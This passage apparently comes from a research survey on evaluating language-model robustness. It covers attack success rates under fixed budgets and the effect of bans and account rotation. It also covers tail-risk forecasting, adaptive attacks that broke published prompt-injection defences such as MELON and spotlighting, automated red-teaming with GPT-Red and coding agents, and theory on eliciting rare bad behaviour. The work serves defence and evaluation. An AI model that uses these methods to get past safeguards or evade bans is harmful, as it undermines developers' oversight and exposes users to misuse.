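Researchers usually test each attack with the number of attempts its inventors chose, and at least one published comparison has set one attack's success rate from a single attempt beside another's from the best of 392. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, August 2026) reran 11 attacks with a shared limit of 100 "target calls" per request, meaning replies from the model under attack. Three of the attacks use fixed templates, one is Best-of-N, and seven have another language model write and revise the prompts. The template attacks used at most eight calls because they ran out of templates. Refusals and practice attempts counted towards the limit, and each attack stopped at its first success. The targets were two sizes of Llama 3.1, two sizes of OpenAI's open gpt-oss model, and GPT-4o.

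He and colleagues measured the attack budget in calls to the target model because every attack of this kind needs them and anyone can count them. Companies also limit these calls. A budget in dollars or computation would account for other resources, but outsiders can only guess how much computation a closed model uses.

The budget changed the ranking. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attack called TAP, which revises its prompts, led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after 5 calls. After 100 calls it trailed by 91.5% to 96.0%. The final gap amounts to only 9 of the 200 requests, and the researchers did not repeat the attacks to see how much the results vary from run to run. But the same thing happened on a second set of 100 requests, averaged over all five models: TAP was ahead by 36.4% to 27.2% at 5 calls, level at 30 and behind by 71.6% to 78.6% at 100. Feng and colleagues had seen a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini,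 where Best-of-N did worse than an attack called ADV-LLM with one attempt but better with 15. (Budgets do not reverse everything. One attack, ReNeLLM, came first at every budget on the second set.)

The study also tested Best-of-N on newer models. With 20 calls per request, it achieved 7% of goals on GPT-5, 2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates are much lower than those from 2024, but 20 attempts is also far fewer than 10,000. A small number of calls hinders a good attack much less than a crude one. With the same 20 calls, a new attack that He and colleagues built from existing techniques achieved 85%, 80% and 46% on the same models.

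Nguyen and colleagues recommend that testers publish a curve of attack success rate against number of attempts, and the results of He and colleagues are a good reason to do so. Readers can then look up the success rate for the number of attempts they expect an attacker to make.

### When attempts are not independent

Testers can measure ASR@K without assuming that attempts are independent, because they only count the goals achieved in at least one of K attempts. The assumption matters when they use the formula to predict a result they have not measured.

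Sometimes the attempts are copies of one another. Zhang and colleagues discovered that their own experiment sent the same prompt each time to a model with its randomness switched off, so their hundred attempts amounted to one. They reran everything with the randomness on, and now advise testers to check what share of the replies are distinct.

Attackers can also use each refusal to revise their next prompt, so *p* may rise from one attempt to the next. If it does, the formula with the initial *p* will underestimate the chance of a successful attack. What attackers learn can also carry over between goals. Someone who needs 1,000 attempts to find a universal jailbreak may then need only one or two for each further goal in the domain.

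The company's response can reduce the advantage of making repeated attempts. A rate limit doesn't change *p*, but it makes a large *K* slow to reach. At 100 attempts a day, 10,000 attempts take more than three months. Monitoring can lower *p*. The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) links related activity across separate sessions. It flagged harmful requests more often as that activity accumulated across sessions, but not as activity accumulated within one conversation.

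Bans can end the attack altogether. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that after each failure the company bans the attacker with probability *q*. The chance *S* of ever succeeding is the chance of succeeding now, plus the chance of failing, escaping a ban and succeeding later:

$$S = p + (1-p)(1-q)\,S \quad\Rightarrow\quad S = \frac{p}{p+q-pq}$$

For model A, with a *p* of 2%, a 10% risk of a ban after each failure limits *S* to about 17%, even if the attacker never gives up. Without bans, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Bans matter even more for attacks that need very many queries. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an automated search that took about 660,000 queries and set off so many warnings that a range of real services would have banned the user.

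This protection depends on how well the company can recognise a returning user. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes that a determined attacker could rotate between accounts. In the example above, an attacker with ten accounts that the company cannot link would succeed about 84% of the time, nearly as often as with no bans. Companies could make this harder by checking identities or payment details more strictly, and opening and switching between many accounts may itself expose the attacker.

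## Are there measures between the average and the worst case?

Even without an attacker, a failure rate of one in a million means about a thousand failures in a billion requests, and some of them may be serious. Several measures therefore focus on the tail of a model's behaviour, meaning its worst few cases, rather than on the average or the single worst case.

A model's rare harmful responses are easy to overlook. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's most predictable response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when it gave 10,000 random responses to each request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The judge may have wrongly flagged some responses as harmful, and such errors build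 up over repeated attempts, but Olmo's much lower figure suggests that they do not explain most of Llama's.

### Giving the bad cases more weight

Suppose testers draw cases *z* at random from a distribution *μ*, and *ℓ*(*z*) is the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on each. In 2021 Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed summarising the losses with a *q*-norm:

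$$\|\ell\|_q = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\big[\ell(z)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

The *q*-norm of a model's losses is their ordinary mean at *q* = 1. A higher *q* gives large losses more weight, and as *q* grows without limit the norm approaches the maximum loss. Rice and colleagues designed this measure for image classifiers, where each case is a small random change to a picture. They argue that a worst-case test can exaggerate the danger from changes that almost never happen, while an average can hide small regions where the network does badly.

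Investors have long used another compromise, conditional value at risk (CVaR), to describe the bad outcomes of a portfolio. It is the mean over the worst share *ρ* of cases:

$$\text{CVaR}_{1-\rho}(\ell) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell(z)\;\big|\;\ell(z)\ge t_\rho\,\big]$$

Here *t*ᵨ is the loss that only the worst fraction *ρ* of cases reach. The measure is again the mean when *ρ* = 1, and it approaches the maximum loss as *ρ* shrinks towards zero.

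Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed ignoring a small share of the changes altogether. Under their definition, a network fails on a picture only if more than a share *ρ* of the permitted changes fool it. For a language model, harmful goals would take the place of pictures, and attacks that testers draw at random from a distribution *π* would take the place of random changes:

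$$R_\rho(f) = \mathbb{E}_{g\sim G}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{\Pr_{a\sim\pi}\big[h(g,f(a(g)))=1\big]>\rho\big\}\Big]$$

The symbol **1**{…} equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the share of goals for which random attacks succeed at a rate above *ρ*.

The table applies all three measures to the two models from the discussion of repeated attempts. Model A does harm on 2% of attempts at every goal. Model B does harm on half of the attempts at a tenth of the goals and never does harm on the other goals. Each goal is one case, and its loss is the chance of harm per attempt.

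| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (*q* = 1) | 2% | 5% |
| *q*-norm, *q* = 2 | 2% | 16% |
| *q*-norm, *q* = 10 | 2% | 40% |
| Mean over the worst tenth of goals | 2% | 50% |
| Maximum | 2% | 50% |
| Goals on which more than 1% of attempts succeed | 100% | 10% |
| Goals on which more than 5% of attempts succeed | 0% | 10% |

Model A looks safer on the first five rows, and its lead grows as the measure approaches the maximum. The last two rows favour different models, so the choice of *ρ* can decide which one looks safer. The row with the 1% threshold resembles the attack success rate after 100 attempts (87% for A and 10% for B), because an attacker who tries 100 times will probably achieve any goal that each attempt has more than a 1% chance of achieving.

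The *q*-norm and CVaR add information only if the loss comes in degrees. If each case is either harmful or harmless and a share *p* of cases are harmful, the *q*-norm is *p* to the power 1/*q*, and CVaR is *p*/*ρ* or 1, whichever is smaller, so neither can rank two models in a different order from the plain average. To get graded losses, testers would have to grade the severity of each harm or estimate the probability of harm for each request by repeating it.

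A network can also score well on an intermediate measure and still do very badly under attack. Robey and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, to withstand most random changes. It classified 88.6% of the photographs correctly under at least 99% of the changes, compared with 82.3% for a network with standard adversarial training. But when an attacker chose the change, its accuracy was only 0.7%, compared with 47.1% for the adversarially trained network. Robey and colleagues consider adversarial training too conservative because it lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs (84.4%, against 93.8% for their network) to guard against a few rare changes. This is a good argument when the changes are random, but not when an opponent chooses them.

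### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Tail measures are hard to estimate by random sampling, because a few rare cases contribute most of the total and the sample may contain none of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict these rare failures from how close the sampled cases come to failing. Their method predicts the result of making a larger number of different requests, unlike SABER, which predicts the result of more attempts at the same goals.

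Every request *x* has an elicitation probability *p*(*x*), the chance that a random response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Jones and colleagues estimated it in three ways. First, they calculated the probability that the model gives one exact harmful answer, chosen in advance. This method takes the least compute, a single pass through the model, but leaves out every other wording. Second, they calculated the probability of only the most revealing word in that answer, given the words before it. Third, they sampled hundreds of responses and counted those that contained the word, which is the most realistic method but takes the most compute.

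They then convert each probability into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), and look at the ten highest. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima, suggests that the share *S* of requests with a score above *ψ* follows a simple rule far out in the tail:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The constants *a* and *b* come from fitting a straight line to the ten scores. Extending the line to *S* = 1/*n* gives *Q*(*n*), the elicitation probability exceeded by one request in *n*. In terms of probabilities, the rule is a power law, so −ln *Q*(*n*) shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

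For example, suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again at each tenfold step, it will be about 2.7 for one request in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000, a probability of 1.7%. A test with 1,000 requests and one response to each would almost certainly have found nothing, yet the forecast is that 100,000 requests will include one that works about once in 60 tries.

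Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, with machine-written requests for instructions on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller experiment that sampled real responses, the average error was a factor of 1.5.

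They also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful response when each of *n* requests gets one response:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-p(x_i)\big)$$

This can be high even when no single request is likely to work. It may be the more relevant figure for a company with heavy traffic.

Later evidence is less favourable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real ChatGPT users' messages labelled "toxic", and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The paper attributes such errors to chance variation in the test sample, tails that curve where the method assumes a straight line, and rare kinds of request missing from the test. A missing kind of request lowers the forecast, which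 makes the model look safer than it is.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. But training can also make a model more predictable and less safe. When they left out a rule that stops the training from raising risk scores, the forecast improved while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

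### Probabilities too small to sample

These forecasts need good estimates of very small probabilities, and counting is a slow way to get them. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They alter the model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version, sample *k* responses *oᵢ* from that version, and correct for the alteration:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(o_i\mid x)}{U(o_i\mid x)}\,h(x,o_i)$$

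*P* is the probability of the response under the original model and *U* is its probability under the unsafe one. If 20% of the unsafe model's responses are harmful, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate is 0.02%. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model.

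Because their estimates took little compute, Angell and colleagues could measure how much the wording of a request affects the chance of a harmful answer. They had another model paraphrase each harmful request 25 times, without trying to break the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer from the open model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective paraphrase. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the chance for another. Estimates for 30% of the paraphrases predicted the worst cases among the other 70%, but the paraphrases were split at random, so those of the same request fell on both sides. This makes the prediction easier than it would be for new requests.

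Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had posed a related problem in which the input varies and the model always gives its most likely output. They asked how to estimate the probability that a random input leads to a particular output when that probability is too small to measure by sampling. They tested single-token outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, in tiny models of one to four layers. They used about 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

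One approach again used importance sampling, this time searching for inputs that produce the token. The other, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find such an input. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines parts from different inputs. Treating the parts as independent turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both approaches did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

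That ranking depends on the scoring. Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates before scoring them, using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the raw estimates and found that the input searches often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Their own method works on activations and breaks a rare event into easier steps, just as a one-in-a-million chance can be split into six successive one-in-ten chances. It did best or tied for best when the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older activation method did better because it tends to overestimate.

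Researchers have since estimated the probabilities of similarly rare events for longer outputs. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjust the weights of a copy of the model until the event becomes common, then correct for the change as in importance sampling. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with the training included. They tested small models (the larger had 2.6 billion parameters), partly because checking such estimates takes so many runs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, uses no samples, but its method applies only to simple networks with random, untrained weights.

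### Inputs from outside the distribution

All these methods start from a known request or distribution of requests. Jones and colleagues assume that the test and the deployment draw on the same distribution, and say that real adversaries may adjust their requests to the model. In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum fitted the forecast to the mildest family of attacks and then tested it on the others, and its squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Including examples of the other families in training corrected the forecast, but a developer cannot include examples of an attack nobody has seen. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough.

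CVaR, the mean over the worst share *ρ* of cases, covers any shift in how common the cases are that makes no case more than 1/*ρ* times as common as before. It equals the highest average that such a shift could produce. For example, an attacker who concentrates on the vulnerable tenth of model B's goals makes them ten times as common, which raises the average from 5% to 50%, the worst-tenth mean. But if ordinary users type some odd phrase once in a billion conversations, an attacker who types it every time makes it a billion times as common, and *ρ* would have to be one in a billion to cover that. If ordinary users never type it, no *ρ* above zero is small enough.

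Jones and colleagues point out that searching directly for failures can find some that are too rare to matter in ordinary use and miss others because testers looked in the wrong place. To combine the two approaches, Wu and Hilton suggest that testers could invent a distribution broad enough to give every possible input some chance of appearing, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output under it.

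If each token is drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, a request opens with a particular two-token phrase with probability 10⁻¹⁰ and a particular five-token phrase with probability 10⁻²⁵, which is too rare for a search to find by chance. Wu and Hilton hope to estimate such probabilities from a model's internals instead. They give the example of a program that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can find an input that yields a chosen code, but the probability of getting that code is easy to work out by treating the codes as random. This method would fail if someone had planted a secret exception in the program, and a backdoor in a language model is that kind of exception.

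## What changes when the attacker adapts to the defence?

How well an attacker does depends on what they can find out about the defence. In a static attack, they work through a fixed list of known attacks and ignore the replies. An adaptive attacker might run a search that uses each reply to improve the next attempt, or study how the defence works and design an attack against it.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested three attacks on MELON, a defence against prompt injection. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from instructions hidden in the material it read, and MELON blocks it. With the open model Llama-3.3-70B, a fixed attack template succeeded 23% of the time. An automated search that learned from the agent's behaviour,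 but had no information about MELON, succeeded 76% of the time. When the researchers gave the search full knowledge of MELON, its success rate rose to 95%.

Recent commercial models show a similar gap at much lower rates. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if four of five judge models agreed. Six fixed disguises per request worked in 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5, so they succeeded on at most 1.0% and 0.2% of requests. A search that revised its prompts based on the replies succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0%. Feedback mattered less on Fable 5.1, where a single persuasive rewording of each request succeeded on 7.6% of requests and the search on 8.8%.

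### Why security researchers assume an informed attacker

Researchers in computer security usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on military ciphers. A developer must choose a defence before release, and attackers can then study it for as long as they like. They may learn the design from a published paper, a former employee or the pattern of the model's refusals. A developer who relies on keeping the design secret may not find out that it has leaked.

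In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define an adaptive attack as one that is built after the defence has been fully specified, uses knowledge of that defence, and is limited only by the threat model. The threat model may keep some things secret, such as the model's weights, but they think the attacker should at least know the architecture and training method and be able to send queries. They also object to artificial limits on computing power. If one classifier takes one second to fool and another takes ten, they do not count the latter as more robust.

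### How the defences of image classifiers fell

The standard attack on an image classifier follows the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless to an attacker but did not remove the classifier's errors. The researchers broke six of these seven completely and one partially.

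One of the six converted the brightness of each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. The row changes in sudden jumps, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues substituted a smooth ramp when they calculated the gradient, and accuracy under attack fell from 50% to 0%. Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its inventors had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried one out by averaging the gradient over many random versions, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%. The two defences that did not hide the gradient both used adversarial training, and the attacks did not refute their claims.

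Athalye and colleagues also recommend counting the best attack on each image, just as an attack success rate counts the best attack on each goal. If two attacks each fool a classifier on a different half of the images, either one alone reduces accuracy to 50%, but together they reduce it to 0%.

By 2020 nearly all researchers proposing new defences tested them with attacks they called adaptive, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 of these defences to cover a variety of ideas, and got round all of them. Many of the researchers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without redesigning it for their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, but no single attack would have worked on all 13 defences. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

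Adversarial training has continued to hold up, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), but it scales poorly to large models.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, found that language model researchers had largely forgotten this lesson. Most tested their defences on fixed lists of old attacks, or with generic automated attacks that used little compute. The team attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

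Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds wording automatically optimised to prevent harmful answers. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters. MELON and Data Sentinel rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

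The researchers used four kinds of attacker, all of which propose candidates, score the results, keep the best and try again:

- A gradient attack uses the model's internals. The researchers found such attacks unreliable on text and used one only against RPO.
- A reinforcement learning attack trains another language model to write attacks. The attacking model made five attempts in each session, with 32 sessions per case, and the training reinforced what worked.
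- A search attack has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per case.
- Human attackers took part in a public competition.

The automated attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and between 96% and 100% against the three defences based on training. The originally reported rate for one of those, MetaSecAlign, was 2%. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker made the model do a different task from the one it was given, with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. The table shows how the search attack did against the other defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents, with two models behind each defence.

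| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

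On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack had a 0% success rate with every defence and with no defence, so it could not show whether any of them helped. The adaptive attack's success rates ranged from 47% to 81%. The 81% for Protect AI excludes some tasks, so it does not show that the filter made the attack more successful. On Gemini, PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the model completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it.

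Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which the agent commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted material. Attacks on such a system would be certain to fail in most of their test cases, though the design suits only some kinds of task. Their results therefore don't show that every defence against prompt injection fails.

More than 500 people entered the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. Together, they still beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that the search also attempted, at least one person always succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. That result compares many people with a single run of a program; of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

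Some of the defences made individual attempts less likely to work. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. But in a scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash, spotlighting raised the share from 28.8% to 43.7%.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues had similar results in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They bypassed all eight defences they tried, each more than half the time.

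### Why fixed test sets wear out

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes that the most widely used jailbreak benchmarks publish their prompts. Developers can therefore block those prompts or train on them. Suppose that 10,000 phrasings get past a model's safeguards and a benchmark contains 100 of them. A developer who trains the model to refuse those 100 will bring the attack success rate on the benchmark down to 0%, but as many as 9,900 other phrasings may still work.

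How well training on attacks carries over to new ones depends on how developers do it. Training on attacks prepared in advance carried over very little in the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more successful approach, in which OpenAI trained an attacking model, also called GPT-Red, alongside a group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their task, so each side had to keep adapting to the other. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

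GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack that the researchers replayed from a 2025 prompt-injection competition. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios, slightly under 4% succeeded. The researchers had also kept some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and some whole types of task, out of the training. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks in these tests, so it often failed against hard new attacks despite resisting all the old ones. The 4% figure may understate the model's vulnerability, since it had trained against the same attacker, although the test also left out the other safeguards in OpenAI's products.

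A bad static score is strong evidence that a defence is weak, because attacks anyone can look up already work against it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) points out that a good score shows that the defence recognises known attacks. Defences with low failure rates in that study's static tests still failed up to 50% of the time under adaptive attack, though the adaptive tests used 40 especially vulnerable cases, which exaggerates the gap. Recognising known attacks is still useful, since it stops people who only copy what they find online. Developers can also easily repeat static tests to check that an update has not brought back an old flaw.

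### AI agents that develop attacks

Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks could not be automated, and at the time a good one required an expert's work. More recent research casts doubt on that claim. For *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents such as Claude Code a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms, a program for scoring new ones and a fixed amount of computation. Each agent read the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm, tested it and repeated the process, largely without human help.

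One target was an open model from OpenAI that filters harmful requests. The best of the agent's algorithms got 80% of 40 new requests about weapons of mass destruction past the filter, compared with 48% for the best published algorithm. The other target was MetaSecAlign, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues had broken. The best new algorithm succeeded against it every time, even though the agent had developed that algorithm on unrelated models. The best earlier algorithm succeeded 82% of the time after automatic tuning.

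These algorithms need access to the target's weights, so outsiders can't run them directly on a closed model. The agents mostly recombined known ideas and did much worse without the full library, so they still relied on human expertise, though in a form that anyone can copy. *Claudini* also cites an earlier benchmark in which the best agents succeeded only 21% of the time against real defences of image classifiers, compared with 75% on practice exercises.

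GPT-Red does not need the weights. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, who attack a system to test it. This is consistent with the competition in which people beat the search, because the 13% is an average over human attacks, whereas Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if any one participant succeeded. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

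Less specialised attackers can adapt too. Franco's search used an open model and no human expert, and when it succeeded, it usually did so within one or two revisions. In threat modelling, it is therefore no longer safe to assume that only a few specialists can adapt. *Claudini* argues that developers should not claim a defence is robust until it has withstood attacks developed by agents.

### Can adaptive tests be standardised?

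A fixed list of attacks gives every developer the same test, but the result of an adaptive test also depends on the testers' skill. Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank defences, and the *AI Security Leaderboard*, which compares companies, used common techniques.

One solution is to standardise the attacker but let its attacks vary. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li keep the 21 scenarios, the attacking models and the scoring fixed, but let the attacker change its approach after each reply. When they counted only the attacker's first message, the success rate was between 0% and 1%, too low to tell the defending models apart. *AutoPI* (2026) describes a way to turn an existing benchmark's fixed templates into an adaptive attack.

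Testers can also fix the attacker's budget. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures the budget in computation and plots the attack's success rate against the amount used. In its example, one model complies on the first attempt and another only on the tenth. With a limit of ten attempts, the success rate is 100% for both, but the second model takes ten times the effort to break. Athalye and colleagues would give a defence no credit for a tenfold delay. That seems right when the delay is a few seconds, but less so when each attempt is expensive or risks a ban.

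Developers can eventually train against a standard attacker, just as they can against a standard list of attacks. OpenAI did this with GPT-Red. Public competitions avoid the problem by bringing in new people. Everyone in a competition attacks the same systems for the same prizes, but turnout and effort vary, so it is hard to compare competitions. A bounty, a standing reward for anyone who breaks the system, leaves attackers to decide how much work the prize is worth. An unclaimed bounty is reassuring only if the reward was large enough to attract skilled people.

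None of these arrangements produces a score that stays valid when the defence changes. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to the final test of a model on data it has never seen. If the developers then modify the defence, testers need a new attack that accounts for the change.

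## Can worst-case safety be proved, or only refuted?

A claim that no permitted attack can make a model do harm covers every attack in the threat model. A single success refutes it, while a thousand failures show only that those thousand attacks did not work. (A weaker claim, such as that attacks can succeed on at most 10% of goals, takes successes on more than 10% of them to refute.)

Proving the claim requires an argument that covers all the permitted attacks at once, which researchers call a certificate. Attacks and certificates bound the adversarial risk from opposite sides:

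$$\text{ASR} \;\le\; R_{\text{adv}} \;\le\; 1 - C$$

Here *C* is the share of goals for which a certificate rules out every permitted attack. The formula assumes that the attack success rate and *C* are measured on the same goals and that the judge makes no mistakes. If attacks succeed on 12% of goals and a certificate covers 50%, the adversarial risk is between 12% and 50%.

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave an automated attack full access to three open models and seven defences. Four of the defences treat a given prompt the same way every time, and models using them refused at most 2% of 50 harmful requests. The other three hide or change parts of the prompt at random, and models using them still refused 62% to 88%. Chen and colleagues doubt that the random defences are that strong. They suspect that the randomness mainly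 hindered the attack's search, because an attacker who can add 20 tokens can change what a request appears to mean. Small faults in an attack can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Against one defence, a shortened version of the attack succeeded 88% of the time, but only 9.3% of the time when the software split the text into tokens differently in the search and the final test.

A single refusal proves even less than a failed search, because two models can refuse the same prompt while giving very different probabilities to harmful responses (*Refusal Is Not Robustness*, 2026). In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute a proven minimum for that probability by exploring the tree of possible responses, starting with the branches most likely to be harmful. This minimum can prove that a prompt is dangerous even when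 harm is very unlikely, but it applies only to that prompt, and an attacker can choose another.

### Why a rare behaviour may be easy to bring out

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, try to prove that training which makes bad behaviour rare cannot make a model safe from attack. They start by writing the model's probability for any text *s* as a mixture:

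$$P(s) = \alpha P_-(s) + (1-\alpha)P_+(s)$$

*P*₋ is an ill-behaved component, *P*₊ is a well-behaved one, and *α* is the weight of *P*₋ before any prompt. One can think of the components as the writing styles of different sources in the training data. Safety training makes *α* small.

A prompt changes the weights, because the model continues a text in the style that best explains it. After prompt *s*, the odds that the ill-behaved component writes the next sentence are

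$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

An attacker therefore wants a prompt that is much more likely under *P*₋ than under *P*₊. The theorem's main assumption is that the two components stay distinguishable: however long the text already is, each further sentence drawn from *P*₋ raises the logarithm of that ratio by more than some fixed *β*, on average. The odds then grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, and some prompt of the following length, in sentences, is enough:

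$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\ln 4\Big)$$

Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to +1, and *ε* is how close the model's expected score must come to the ill-behaved component's. With *β* = 5 and *ε* = 0.1, four sentences from the attacker are enough if *α* is one in a million. If the behaviour is a million times rarer, with *α* at one in a trillion, seven are enough.

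Other precautions also lengthen the prompt an attacker needs without stopping the attack. If the developer puts safety instructions in front of every conversation, the attacker's text must grow in proportion to their length. The model's refusals during a conversation strengthen the well-behaved component, and the attacker has to outweigh those too. Picking the best of 1,000 responses adds only ln 1,000 / *β* sentences to the attacker's prompt, or about 1.4 in this example.

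Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2. They trained a copy to express an undesired attitude, such as disagreeableness, then prompted the chat model with text from the copy. The chat model adopted the attitude after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. They also estimated that *β* was five times higher after safety training than before it, and conjectured that the training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out. They tested only attitudes, not dangerous technical help, which is harder to get from a model.

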